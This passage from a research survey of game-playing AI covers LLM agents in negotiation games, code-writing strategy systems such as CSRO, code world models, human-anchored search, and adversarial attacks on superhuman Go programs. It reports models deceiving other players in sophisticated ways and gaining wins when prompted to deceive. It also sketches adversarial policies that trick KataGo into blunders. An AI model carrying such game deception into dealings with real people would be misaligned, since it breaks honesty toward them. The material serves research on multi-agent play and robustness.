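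Both plans require a player to predict what others will infer from an event that hasn't happened yet. They show that current models can at least sometimes deceive in quite sophisticated ways. Patel chose these two plans because they impressed him, so they don't show how often such plans succeed. He also finds that current models are still limited in long-range strategy and reasoning.

Cooperation is also easier when every teammate is a copy of the same model, because a copy is likely to understand a hint as its sender meant it. Plomecka and colleagues form teams this way in their two team games. Language models may share more conventions with people than self-play agents in Hanabi did, but neither ranking tests whether they do.

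Smaller rankings need even more caution. Clocktower Radio, a separate project using the same game, lists Kimi K2.6 first at 1747 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro second at 1743. Each rating comes from at most 34 matches and has a margin of error of more than 100 points. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven older models using ten Werewolf matches per pair. Two equally good models would often split ten matches seven to three.

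### Long games and unfamiliar rules

An experiment with the strategy game Civilization VI shows how a prompted agent can fail over a longer period. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a developer connected an agent to the game through 76 software tools. The agent had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory, but French culture had been spreading through the world's cities for about 100 turns. The agent noticed too late to stop it peacefully. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won.

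The developer blames part of this on what he calls the sensorium effect. A person playing Civilization sees the map, the units and the notifications at once. The agent sees only what it requests through a tool, so it can't respond to a threat it hasn't looked up. In another game, France spread its religion for 76 turns while the agent built up its science, even though the agent had tools to track religion and instructions to use them. Duffy and colleagues' harness avoids much of this problem by placing the nearest threats in every prompt, but its designers had to decide in advance what counted as a threat. The Civilization examples are single games from the first half of 2026, so they illustrate a weakness but don't show how common it is or whether later models share it.

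Success at well-known games also doesn't show how a model would cope with a new one. Chess, poker and Werewolf all appear in the text that models learn from. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games they haven't seen, whose rules they must discover. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a single action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, and sometimes they mistook the game for one they knew. Broad pretraining can therefore mislead a model when a new situation looks like an old one. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are evidence only about that generation.

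Diplomacy's rules are well known, but working out what a set of orders will do can still be difficult. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests models on this by taking 504 turns from Diplomacy games, changing one player's orders, for example by choosing legal orders at random, and asking a model to predict the next board. A game engine supplies the correct answer. The result depends heavily on the other players' orders, which determine which moves bounce and which support is cut. Models fine-tuned for the task predicted the effects of the changed orders much better when they could see the other players' orders. Prompted models showed no comparable gain. This counts against the idea that reasoning during play is enough for unfamiliar positions and suggests that a prompted agent would benefit from a reliable simulator.

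Self-play can also be the stronger method in games where people's habits matter less. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a two-player card game with chance and hidden information, using league self-play, in which agents train against a varied pool of other agents. The agents beat two open-source language models, each of which played 4,400 games in the evaluation. The test doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would have done.

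### Games with people

The rankings above come from games without human players. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a rare exception. Its game is a simplified relative of the board game Risk, with four players on a map of 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions. Players can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their agreements.

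Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games, with one person facing three prompted agents in each. People won 41.5% of the games, compared with an even share of 25%. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with agents in all four seats. From the positions that people had played, a mixture of six models won 22.0% of games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six, won 44.6%.

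So a prompted model from early 2026 did about as well as these people. But with only 82 games, the real difference could be ten percentage points either way. The participants weren't expert players, and the designers deliberately made the game less tactically demanding than Risk. Most importantly, Gemini's result comes from games against other models. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test the newest models, which might well do better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is now almost 200 points below Gemini 4 Carbon in Game Arena.

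People also negotiated differently from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They accepted an offer without a counteroffer in 56.3% of cases, compared with 79.8% for Gemini. They promised to send troops to help the other player in about one of every 16 deals, while Gemini did so in about one of every two. An agent used to partners like Gemini could easily overestimate how much help a person will give.

O'Neill and colleagues tried to reduce this gap with instructions alone, using more starting positions. The mixture of models won 22.2% of games with the normal prompt and 30.9% when the prompt told them to negotiate more aggressively. Telling them to seek more support had the same effect, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised the figure to 32.7%. This is good evidence that a prompt can improve an agent's strategy without training. But the opponents were again models, which accept most offers, and tougher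 bargaining might gain less from people who also bargain hard.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) found a similar difference after classifying the tactics in about 4,000 human games. Discussing specific moves, building rapport and offering reassurance best predicted a player's success. When prompted models replied to messages from these games, they used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning brought them closer. The models didn't play any games, so it is unknown whether more human-like messages would help them win more often or make them better allies.

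## Language models that write strategies and game simulators as code

A prompted agent has to call its language model for every move, and it can get the rules wrong. A model can avoid both problems by writing a program before the game starts and letting the program play.

Researchers have had language models write two kinds of program for playing games. A code policy turns observations into actions. A code world model simulates the game's rules, and an ordinary search algorithm uses this simulator to choose moves.

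### Policy-space response oracles

A strategy that a model writes in one attempt may have weaknesses that only show up in play. Several systems therefore improve code policies through a form of self-play called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. PSRO keeps every policy it has produced and works in rounds:

1. Play all the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
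2. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy is the only move, and compute its equilibrium. The result is a mixture σ, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Find a best response to an opponent who draws a policy from σ.
4. Add this response to the set and start again.

The third step looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma}\big[u(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

where *u*(π, π′) is the expected score of π against π′. The "oracle" is whatever method finds this policy.

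Suppose the game is a single throw of rock-paper-scissors and the set of policies contains only "always rock". The best response is "always paper". Once that is added to the table, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper because paper beats rock, so the next best response is "always scissors". An agent that trained only against its latest opponent would go back to rock and keep cycling. PSRO still has all three policies in its table, so its next equilibrium gives each a probability of one third, and no other policy can beat that mixture on average.

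The oracle is usually a neural network trained on a very large number of games. Versions of PSRO that use such networks have done very well in StarCraft and a variant of Stratego. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) replaced the network with a language model that writes a program to beat the current mixture. Their demonstration, often called LLM-PSRO, used checkers and let visitors inspect the programs and play against them. It compared the programs only with one another, so it doesn't show how strong they were by any outside standard.

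### Code-Space Response Oracles

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) developed this idea further and tested it against outside opponents. Their method, CSRO, runs for 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the oracle. In each round, the system computes the payoff table and the equilibrium mixture as in PSRO. It then builds a prompt containing the rules, the required program format and information about the opponents in the mixture, which can be their source code or a language model's description of how they play.

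The team compared three ways of producing the new program. In the simplest, the model writes it in one attempt. In the second, the system plays the new program against the mixture. If the program loses on average, the model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model makes many changes to programs in parallel and builds on the versions that score best.

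Prompts can become too long as the set of programs grows, so the team tried showing the model only the five opponents with the most weight in the mixture, or only those above a minimum weight.

A related paper, *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), has the model rewrite the PSRO algorithm itself instead of a strategy.

### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots

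The main test was a match of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is an equilibrium strategy with an expected score of zero against any opponent. To do better, a player has to find patterns in the opponent's throws without becoming predictable. Hennes and colleagues used 43 hand-written bots as opponents, most of them created for two international competitions. Some always play rock, while the best combine many prediction methods.

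In the table below, the average return is the mean score across the 43 bots. The worst loss is the score lost to the most damaging bot, and the combined score is the average return minus the worst loss.

| Agent | Average return | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompted Gemma 3 model, 27 billion parameters | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| CSRO, repeated attempts, code of top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
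| CSRO, repeated attempts, descriptions | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, one attempt, descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve, descriptions | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, one attempt, code | 166.6 | 220.9 | −54.3 |
| CSRO, one attempt, no opponent information | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The prompted model reads the record of past throws, predicts the next one, and plays whatever beats the prediction. It scored about 4 points higher than the best version of CSRO, but the difference is smaller than CSRO's margin of error (9.8), so the two are roughly level. CSRO's score of 122.1 is the best result from 13 versions that received information about their opponents, so it somewhat overstates CSRO's performance. The main advantage of code here is that a finished program can play any number of matches without calling a model,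 while the prompted agent calls its model 1,000 times per match.

Beating the neural network means little, since the network did far worse than random play would have. Two earlier agents that Hennes and colleagues cite for comparison did better than any version of CSRO. An older prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 155.2, and an agent that learned through self-play without a language model scored 148.5.

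Information about opponents affected the worst loss much more than the average return. Among the versions that wrote each program in one attempt, the worst loss was 67 with descriptions of the opponents, 221 with their source code, and 614 with neither. The average return was 135 with neither and 130 with descriptions, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

Which opponents the model saw also made a large difference. When it could make repeated attempts and saw source code, the combined score was 122.1 with the top five opponents but −125.8 with only those above the minimum weight. The equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program. The team suggests that the model then sees a single opponent and writes a narrow counter to it.

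AlphaEvolve had the lowest worst loss but also a low average return. It is probably the strongest of the three optimisers, but it optimises against the equilibrium mixture, which gives little weight to weak programs. It therefore gains little from learning to exploit a bot that always plays rock.

The program with the highest average return (238.3) would have placed between second and third in the original competition. It contains 32 predictors, which look for patterns such as repeated sequences or a habit of copying the last throw. Some predict what the opponent expects the program to do. After each throw, every predictor's score shrinks by 1.5%, and those that predicted correctly gain a point. The predictors then vote on the opponent's next throw, with each vote weighted by the fifth power of the predictor's score. Over a long match, a predictor that is right 60% of the time gets about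 19 times as much weight as one that is right a third of the time, the rate expected by chance.

### A poker program and its model of the opponent

The second test was Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player has one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. Each match lasted 100 hands. The three test opponents were a bot that closely approximates the equilibrium policy for a single hand, a bot that always calls, and a bot that folds whenever it can.

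| Agent | Against equilibrium | Against always call | Against always fold | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
| CSRO, repeated attempts | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 43.8 |
| CSRO, one attempt | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| Equilibrium policy | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |
| PSRO with a neural network | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |

The AlphaEvolve version lost little to the equilibrium policy and had a higher average than that policy did. Its advantage came entirely from play against the bot that always calls, since the equilibrium policy did better against the bot that folds. The test used only three opponents, two of them extremely simple, so it shows that the programs can exploit an obvious habit but gives little evidence about subtler ones.

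The program with the highest average return in this game shows how such a model of the opponent can work. For each betting situation, it counts how often the opponent has folded, called and raised, starting each count at 1 so that no action ever looks impossible. If the opponent has faced a situation ten times and folded eight, the estimated chance of a fold is (8 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 69%. The program then estimates the value of a raise as

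$$f P + (1 - f) S$$

where *f* is the chance of a fold, *P* is the pot, and *S* is the expected result if the opponent calls and the players compare cards. Suppose the pot is 4 chips and the program has a weak hand, so *S* is −3. Before it has seen the opponent act, *f* is one third and raising loses 0.7 chips on average. After eight folds in ten, raising gains 1.8 chips, so the program bluffs.

The program also estimates the opponent's card from the betting. If the opponent raises in the first round, it multiplies the weight of a jack by 0.1, a queen by 0.7 and a king by 2. If the weights were equal before the raise, a king is then 71% likely.

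Hennes and colleagues argue that people can inspect such programs, unlike neural networks. Reading this one reveals what looks like a mistake, which supports their case. A player holding a queen could face two jacks, one queen or two kings, but the program gives all three ranks the same starting weight. The comments are less reliable than the code. According to them, a "bravery" setting adapts at the start of each hand, but the function that should adapt it only records the player's seat.

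### Choosing opponents to practise against

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule than PSRO for admitting new programs to its pool. The programs play a wrestling game in which two balls try to knock each other out of a ring. A language model writes a new program after seeing the three highest-rated ones in the pool. Given a second prompt, a model then analyses records of the new program's matches and suggests corrections. The program joins the pool once it wins more than 60% of its matches against the others. After 20 improvements, the resulting program won every match against programs from simpler prompting methods. But each comparison used only ten matches, and none of the rival programs had been able to practise against the pool.

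*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) is a much harder test. Each model has one hour to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. The model starts with a bot that only gathers minerals, two standard code libraries, and the source code of three demonstration bots. During the hour it can play practice games and read the logs, but it has no internet access. Each model does this five times. The resulting bots then play 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people.

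GPT-6 Astra had the highest win rate, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at just over a tenth of the cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37% and 39% of their games. The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest bots was the best predictor of its win rate. The top three models began playing those bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. This is a correlation across only nine models, and better models may choose stronger practice opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, since it won 37% of its games after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

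Even GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three best human-written bots. The one-hour limit is partly responsible, but other conditions helped the models. The games used only three maps and one of StarCraft's three races, and the models could practice beforehand against every opponent in the final test.

### Whether code policies suit people

CSRO and StarSkirmish reward programs for winning, and neither does anything to keep their play close to human play. The human knowledge in these programs comes from the language model's training text and, in StarSkirmish, from practice against bots that people wrote. The poker program would use its counts to adapt to a person who folds too often, just as it does with a bot. But it needs many similar situations to learn such a habit, whereas a Diplomacy player may see a particular kind of betrayal only once.

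A person also can't give CSRO the source code it relies on. *RevengeBench* (2026) studies one possible substitute, in which a model reconstructs an opponent's program from the opponent's behaviour. A coding agent is then given the reconstruction, the real program or no code, and writes a counter-strategy. The opponent in these experiments is a fixed program, so its strategy is much easier to reconstruct than that of a person who changes tactics.

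Cooperation also requires compatible conventions. Chirra and colleagues had coding agents write programs for Overcooked V2 that were meant to work with partners from independent runs. Each agent writes a policy, tests it in games and revises it, without seeing the game's source code or using the internet. The agents coordinated much better than standard self-play methods. Two agents that start with similar knowledge of what a sensible partner does will probably choose more similar conventions than two neural networks that start from random weights. That would explain why their programs work well together, but it doesn't guarantee that people share those conventions.

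In one version of their Hanabi experiment, Chirra and colleagues give the agent the conventions of the H-group, a community of human players. A model can turn written conventions into code without thousands of recorded games. This is similar to the single-sentence instructions in InstructRL, but a program can follow a whole rulebook. This approach doesn't help when people follow an unwritten convention. Chirra and colleagues also quote an average score of 5.7 from 25 games of a nine-card memory task, but people played those games with one another, so the score doesn't show how well the programs would play with people.

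Language models can also write training partners as code. In *PopGen* (2026), a language model writes programs that each follow a particular behaviour, and a separate agent learns to cooperate with all of them. The paper compares this with having the model write a reward function for each behaviour and training a neural network on that reward. Agents trained with the programs scored higher with new partners in all four environments, and the programs followed their intended behaviours more closely. This could help with the cook who prefers tomato soup, since a model can write a program that makes tomato soup, but the model still has to come up with that preference first.

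### Code world models

In the second design, the language model writes a simulator of the game instead of choosing a strategy. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) give Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game and records of their agent playing it five times with random moves. The model then writes a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, update the position after a move, determine what each player can see, and calculate the score. Dice rolls and card deals count as moves by an extra player called chance.

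The system then tests the program on every step of the recorded games. If the program predicts the wrong position, reward or set of legal moves, the model receives the error and revises the code. The system keeps many versions and usually has the model revise one that has passed many tests or has been revised only a few times. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to the model. During play, Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations on the finished program before each move.

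Games with hidden information need another function, because the search has to start from a complete position and the player sees only part of it. In a poker game with one jack, one queen and one king, for example, if the agent holds the king, the opponent has either the jack or the queen. The model writes an inference function that proposes a complete history of the game, including the deal. The system runs this history through the simulator to check that it produces what the agent saw. The search then draws many such histories and combines the results.

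This check shows that a history is possible but not how likely it is. If the opponent has just raised, a person would suspect they hold the queen, but a function that proposes the jack half the time still passes the check. The poker program from CSRO did take the opponent's bets into account in this way.

The team also tried a harder version in which the recorded games never reveal hidden cards. The system can then test only whether the inference function and the simulator together reproduce what the player saw. Inference accuracy fell in most games, for example from 100% to 67% on new positions in a bargaining game, but the agent's results did not get much worse.

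For some games the model also writes value functions. The system has no correct answers to test these against, so it chooses among them by running a tournament on the simulator. The value functions improved play in only two of the ten games.

### Results on known and new games

Lehrach and colleagues invented four of the ten games themselves, so the model couldn't have seen their rules in its training text. The agent's main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The table shows the seven games with wins, losses and draws, with 200 matches in each:

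| Game | New | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | Yes | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 166 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Hand of War | Yes | 68 | 118 | 14 | 16 |

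A player who fails to give a legal move forfeits, and the interface didn't list the legal moves. The results in backgammon and generalised chess therefore show mainly that Gemini couldn't name a legal move. A harness that lists them, like the one Duffy and colleagues built for Diplomacy, would have removed much of the advantage over Gemini in these two games, and newer models might need less help. Connect Four, generalised tic-tac-toe and Quadranto are better evidence that search on a simulator beats prompting, because Gemini finished most of those matches and still lost heavily.

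Hand of War was the exception. Gemini won more often than the agent, although 50 of the agent's 118 losses were forfeits. The agent did better when its training records hid the cards, winning 95 games and losing 67. The team suggests that hiding the cards let the model write a simpler simulator.

In the other three games, the agent clearly outscored Gemini at bargaining and did about as well or better at Leduc poker. It also beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini forfeited almost every match. The model never produced an accurate simulator for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. Against an opponent using the true rules, the agent forfeited 94% of its matches.

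That opponent ran the same kind of search on the real game code, so playing against it is a good test of the simulators. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two agents as about equally good in all five games without hidden information, but their table shows that the agent using the simulators lost 185 of 200 matches of backgammon. Its simulators had predicted 99.9% of the test transitions correctly. The paper doesn't explain the losses, which could have come from the simulator or some other difference between the agents.

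Writing a game simulator has so far required a large model and many revisions. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write simulators. Training made its programs more likely to run and follow the rules, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

### How an accurate simulator can still lose

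*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a simulator can pass every test and still make an agent play badly. The tests come from random games, while search focuses on positions that matter to good players. The tests may therefore miss a rule that applies only in those positions.

His example is the generalised chess from Lehrach and colleagues' paper. Players on a five-by-five board try to capture the enemy general. He added a rule that if both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between agents that search. An agent without the rule treats reaching the limit as a draw, so it has little reason to protect a lead in pieces.

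To isolate the effect, he first gave an agent a hand-written simulator that lacked only this rule. The simulator was correct for more than 98% of the positions that the agent's search visited. Counting draws as half a win, the agent scored 40.4% without the rule, compared with 49.5% in the same seat when both sides used the full rules. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the 9.1-percentage-point difference is far larger than chance would explain.

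He then had GPT-5.4 mini write simulators from a description that omitted the extra rule. Nine of the 20 simulators passed every test, because the random games in the tests happened not to include a case where the rule mattered. Agents using these nine scored 34.5%. When he included the rule in the description, all 20 simulators passed and the agents scored 47.1%.

If the rule shows up in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that *N* games all miss it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. The expected loss is therefore

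$$\kappa\,(1-r)^N$$

where κ is the cost of playing without the rule. With *r* at 2.5%, a test on 40 games misses the rule 36% of the time, and a test on 80 games misses it 13% of the time. Five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss it 88% of the time. Their model had the full written rules, though, so a missed case would matter only if it had translated the rule wrongly. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) extends the same analysis to simulators of continuous systems.

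The loss κ also has an upper limit. The agent behaves exactly as it would with a correct simulator until its search uses the faulty part. If scores run from 0 to 1, its average loss therefore can't exceed the probability that the search uses that part during a game. This includes use in imagined positions, because an error there can make the search reject a good plan even if the position never arises.

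More examples did not solve the problem. Aguilar Martín gave the models 54 real cases in which the rule decided the game, and they still left it out of their code. In another experiment, the error messages showed the correct result beside the wrong one, but all 12 simulators still lacked the rule, even though the model had fixed everything else in nine of them. Stating the rule in words solved the problem immediately. He concludes that the models translate rules into code but don't infer missing ones. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the GPT-5 family, with a few checks on two other models, so newer models may do better.

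The problem isn't universal. He found no such gap in small games with complete rules, and he chose the extra rule because it was rare in random play but important in good play. None of the five rules he tried in Connect Four met both conditions.

### Errors about hidden information

The inference function can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show this. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the one safe move on each turn, and any other move loses immediately. After eight turns each, the players guess each other's type. A player can work out the other's type from a single safe move.

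He wrote an inference function that is correct until just before the final guess, when it reverses the opponent's type. Two random players both survive that long in only one of every 65,536 games on average, so a test on 2,000 random games found no errors in 8,156 checks. An agent using the function then lost all 1,200 of its games against one using a correct function, while two agents with correct functions always drew. Beacon is artificial, and no language model wrote the faulty function, but the example shows that such a failure is possible.

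Testing a simulator only on how positions change can miss errors about hidden information. In a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square, a model that had not been told about the hidden square wrote a simulator that was perfectly accurate on moves and results but right about what players could see only 2% of the time.

The remedy is to test the simulator in positions that good play reaches. In Beacon, replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent agents exposed the error. But this requires a correct version of the game and a competent player, which a developer may not have for a new game. Serapio and colleagues instead have a large language model read the rules and write roughly five short scenarios to check the simulator, including unusual ones such as a draw at the turn limit. This could catch an error in a rule that random play seldom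 reaches, provided the written rules mention that rule.

### What the search assumes about other players

A perfect simulator of a game's rules contains no information about how people play. In the game where two allies must attack the same city, it can't show that people nearly always choose Munich.

The search in Lehrach and colleagues usually estimates the value of a new position by playing ten games to the end with random moves for everyone. Its inference functions treat every legal action by another player as equally likely. The team also trained neural networks inside the simulators as an alternative to search, but against an opponent that also moved at random. These assumptions can work in Connect Four, where enough search finds the strong replies. They are less suitable for bargaining, where the value of an offer depends on whether the other person will accept it.

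A developer could use a policy trained to imitate people as the tree search's prior, as the chess program Allie does. The language model would still supply the rules, but training the policy would again require records of human play.

Diplomacy would also be harder than these ten games, which all have two players and at most 5,555 possible actions, far fewer than a Diplomacy player with five units has. Cicero and Diplodocus could simulate Diplomacy's rules exactly but still needed policies trained on human games to decide which few actions to consider.

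## Do hybrids handle rare situations better?

Suppose Austria is losing a game of Diplomacy and starts handing its centres to Russia instead of defending itself. France's best reply is a convoy that people almost never order. An agent playing France could miss this reply because it never considers the convoy, because it misjudges the position that would follow, or because it expects Austria to keep defending, as most people would, which makes the convoy look pointless.

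No study has put every approach through the same rare situations. The separate results suggest that human data helps most with predicting other players, while finding and valuing an unusual action depends more on the agent's training and search. The table shows what each approach relies on:

| Approach | Actions it considers | How it values them | What it expects of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone (DORA) | Those its own network proposes, sometimes with variants | Value function from games among copies | The same play as its copies |
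| Search close to human play (piKL-HedgeBot) | Those people play most | Value function from human games | Human-like play |
| Self-play with a human anchor (Diplodocus) | Those its self-play network proposes | Value function from self-play with human-like players | A mixture of human-like and stronger play |
| Prompted language model | Any it comes up with | Written reasoning | Whatever its training text suggests |
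| Code policy | Those its program can produce | Formulas in the program | Fixed rules or counts of past actions |
| Search on a code world model | Every legal action, in small games | Simulated games | Good play within the search, random play beyond it |

### The advantage an unusual action needs

Take two actions in piKL, a promising but unusual action *a* and the usual action *b*. The policy that Jacob and colleagues derived gives each action a probability proportional to τ exp(Q/λ), so it prefers *a* to *b* when

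$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda} > \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

$$Q(a) - Q(b) > \lambda \ln\frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(a)}$$

Suppose people choose *b* 90% of the time and *a* 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 900 and its logarithm is about 6.8, so the expected score of *a* must be higher by 6.8λ. On a scale where an outright win is worth 1, this gives:

| Anchor strength λ | Advantage that *a* needs | Where this λ appears |
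|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | The most human-like piKL-HedgeBot |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | Diplodocus on the first turn |
| 0.003 | 0.020 | Cicero |
| 0.001 | 0.0068 | The highest-scoring piKL-HedgeBot |
| 0.0001 | 0.00068 | Diplodocus on later turns |

At λ = 0.1, an agent with an even share of 0.14 would prefer an unusual action only if it raised the agent's expected score to 0.82. Such actions are rarely available, so the agent will nearly always prefer the usual one. At Diplodocus's usual setting, an improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

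Just above the threshold, piKL still plays both actions about equally often. To play *a* ten times as often as *b*, it needs a further advantage of λ ln 10, which is 0.23 at λ = 0.1. Cicero always takes the action with the highest total, so it switches to *a* as soon as the advantage passes 0.020.

The logarithm grows slowly, so when λ is low, actions that are rarer still aren't much harder for the agent to choose. If people chose *a* once in a million times, Diplodocus would need an advantage of 0.0014. An agent with λ = 0.1 would need 1.37, which is impossible when scores run from 0 to 1. The penalty can therefore stop an agent tuned to predict people from choosing a good but unusual action, but it has little effect on Cicero and almost none on Diplodocus.

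### Actions the search never examines

The threshold matters only for actions that the search evaluates. piKL-HedgeBot samples actions from its imitation policy and keeps up to 30 of the most likely ones for each player. Suppose 100 unusual actions, including the convoy, share the remaining 10% of human choices equally. The usual action takes one place on the list, which leaves at most 29 for the others, so the convoy has at most a 29% chance of being included. If it is left out, the search never computes its expected score, and lowering λ makes no difference.

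Diplodocus also considers up to 30 actions per player, but Bakhtin and colleagues explain that it takes them from a proposal network trained through self-play. If the convoy turned out well in similar positions during training, the network may propose it even though people don't play it. The network can still learn only from actions that came up in training, and Diplodocus doesn't use DORA's separate search for missed actions. Cicero draws candidates from both a human-like policy and a self-play policy, so an unusual action can be included if either policy suggests it.

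The same limit applies to the other players' actions. If Austria's candidate moves don't include handing centres to Russia, the agent will plan its reply to some other move.

A prompted language model has no such list unless its harness supplies one. It might suggest the convoy because its training text describes similar tricks, but it may also choose the first sensible plan without checking the alternatives. Search on a code world model can check all the alternatives in a small game, but not in Diplomacy.

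A hybrid could combine these strengths by using a language model to suggest unusual actions and a search to evaluate them. Gemp and colleagues' solver does something similar when it looks for new tones of voice and keeps the one that scores best. The same method could work for orders, though the scores would still depend on the value function.

### When both the anchor and the values may be wrong

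An anchor policy is probably least reliable in the kinds of positions with the fewest human records. If people choose an action 5% of the time in a certain kind of position, it should appear about 50 times in 1,000 recorded examples, but there is a 60% chance that it never appears in ten. A neural network reduces this problem by learning from similar positions, but more unusual positions have fewer similar ones to learn from. Cicero's language model had the same difficulty with hostile intents.

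Search and a low λ can help correct errors in the anchor. If the anchor makes a good action 1,000 times too unlikely, the action needs an extra advantage of λ ln 1,000 to compensate, which is 0.0007 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.69 at λ = 0.1. A thousandfold error would hardly affect Diplodocus's own choice, provided the action was on its list.

But this reply depends on the value function being accurate, and the value function may also have been trained on few similar positions. Suppose 30 candidate actions are equally good, and each estimated score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate will then be about 0.04 too high on average. With a very low λ, the agent will choose the action with that estimate, however unusual it is. With λ = 0.01, an action as unusual as the convoy would need an apparent advantage of 0.068, and an advantage due only to error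 would usually be smaller than that. In practice, the errors for similar actions will often go in the same direction, which makes the effect smaller.

A low λ protects against a bad anchor and a high λ protects against bad value estimates, but in a rare situation the anchor and the estimates may both be bad. Self-play should improve the estimates for positions that strong, human-like players reach, such as stalemate lines, but it can't do much for positions that never come up in training.

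The experts who reviewed Diplodocus's games provide a little direct evidence. One was particularly impressed by a game in which Diplodocus-High, playing Austria, handled odd situations and won outright despite attacks on several fronts. Another described a different Austrian game in which it moved into Scandinavia on the way to 18 centres, and added that "there can't be a lot of training data for that". The first expert also found some of its play as Italy and France highly questionable, but this was in 1901, the part of the game with the most human records. These are impressions of single games, and nobody gave the same positions to other agents.

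### Predicting people who act at their own expense

DORA chooses its moves as if the other players were copies of itself. One of the experts noticed that when DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly acted as if Russia would not attack. An agent with a human anchor should make fewer such mistakes, because the anchor reflects what people usually do.

However, piKL's search also assumes that people care about their own scores, which can be a poor assumption after a betrayal. Suppose people in Austria's position take revenge 5% of the time, and revenge lowers their expected score by 0.05 compared with any alternative. Diplodocus models Austria with a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, each equally likely. The piKL formula gives revenge a probability of 3.1% at λ = 0.1 and almost zero at the other three settings, for an average of 0.8%.

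In this example, the search lowers the predicted probability of revenge to about a sixth of its rate in human games, so the plain imitation policy would predict Austria better. The same adjustment helps when the damaging action is a blunder that a careful player would avoid. The formula treats blunders and revenge alike because it accounts only for how much each would hurt the player's position. If Austria has nothing left to lose, the prediction stays at 5%.

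A language model has been trained on many accounts of revenge, and it could recognise an angry message as a warning. Estimating how often people carry out such threats is harder. O'Neill and colleagues found that Gemini accepted offers far more often than people did, which suggests that a model's own behaviour, at least, is a poor guide to what people will do.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

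Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where the theoretical case for self-play is strongest. The current training run of KataGo, a leading open-source program, has produced more than 106 million training games since 2020. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attackers win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

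Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developers start a small share of self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions like those in the attacks.
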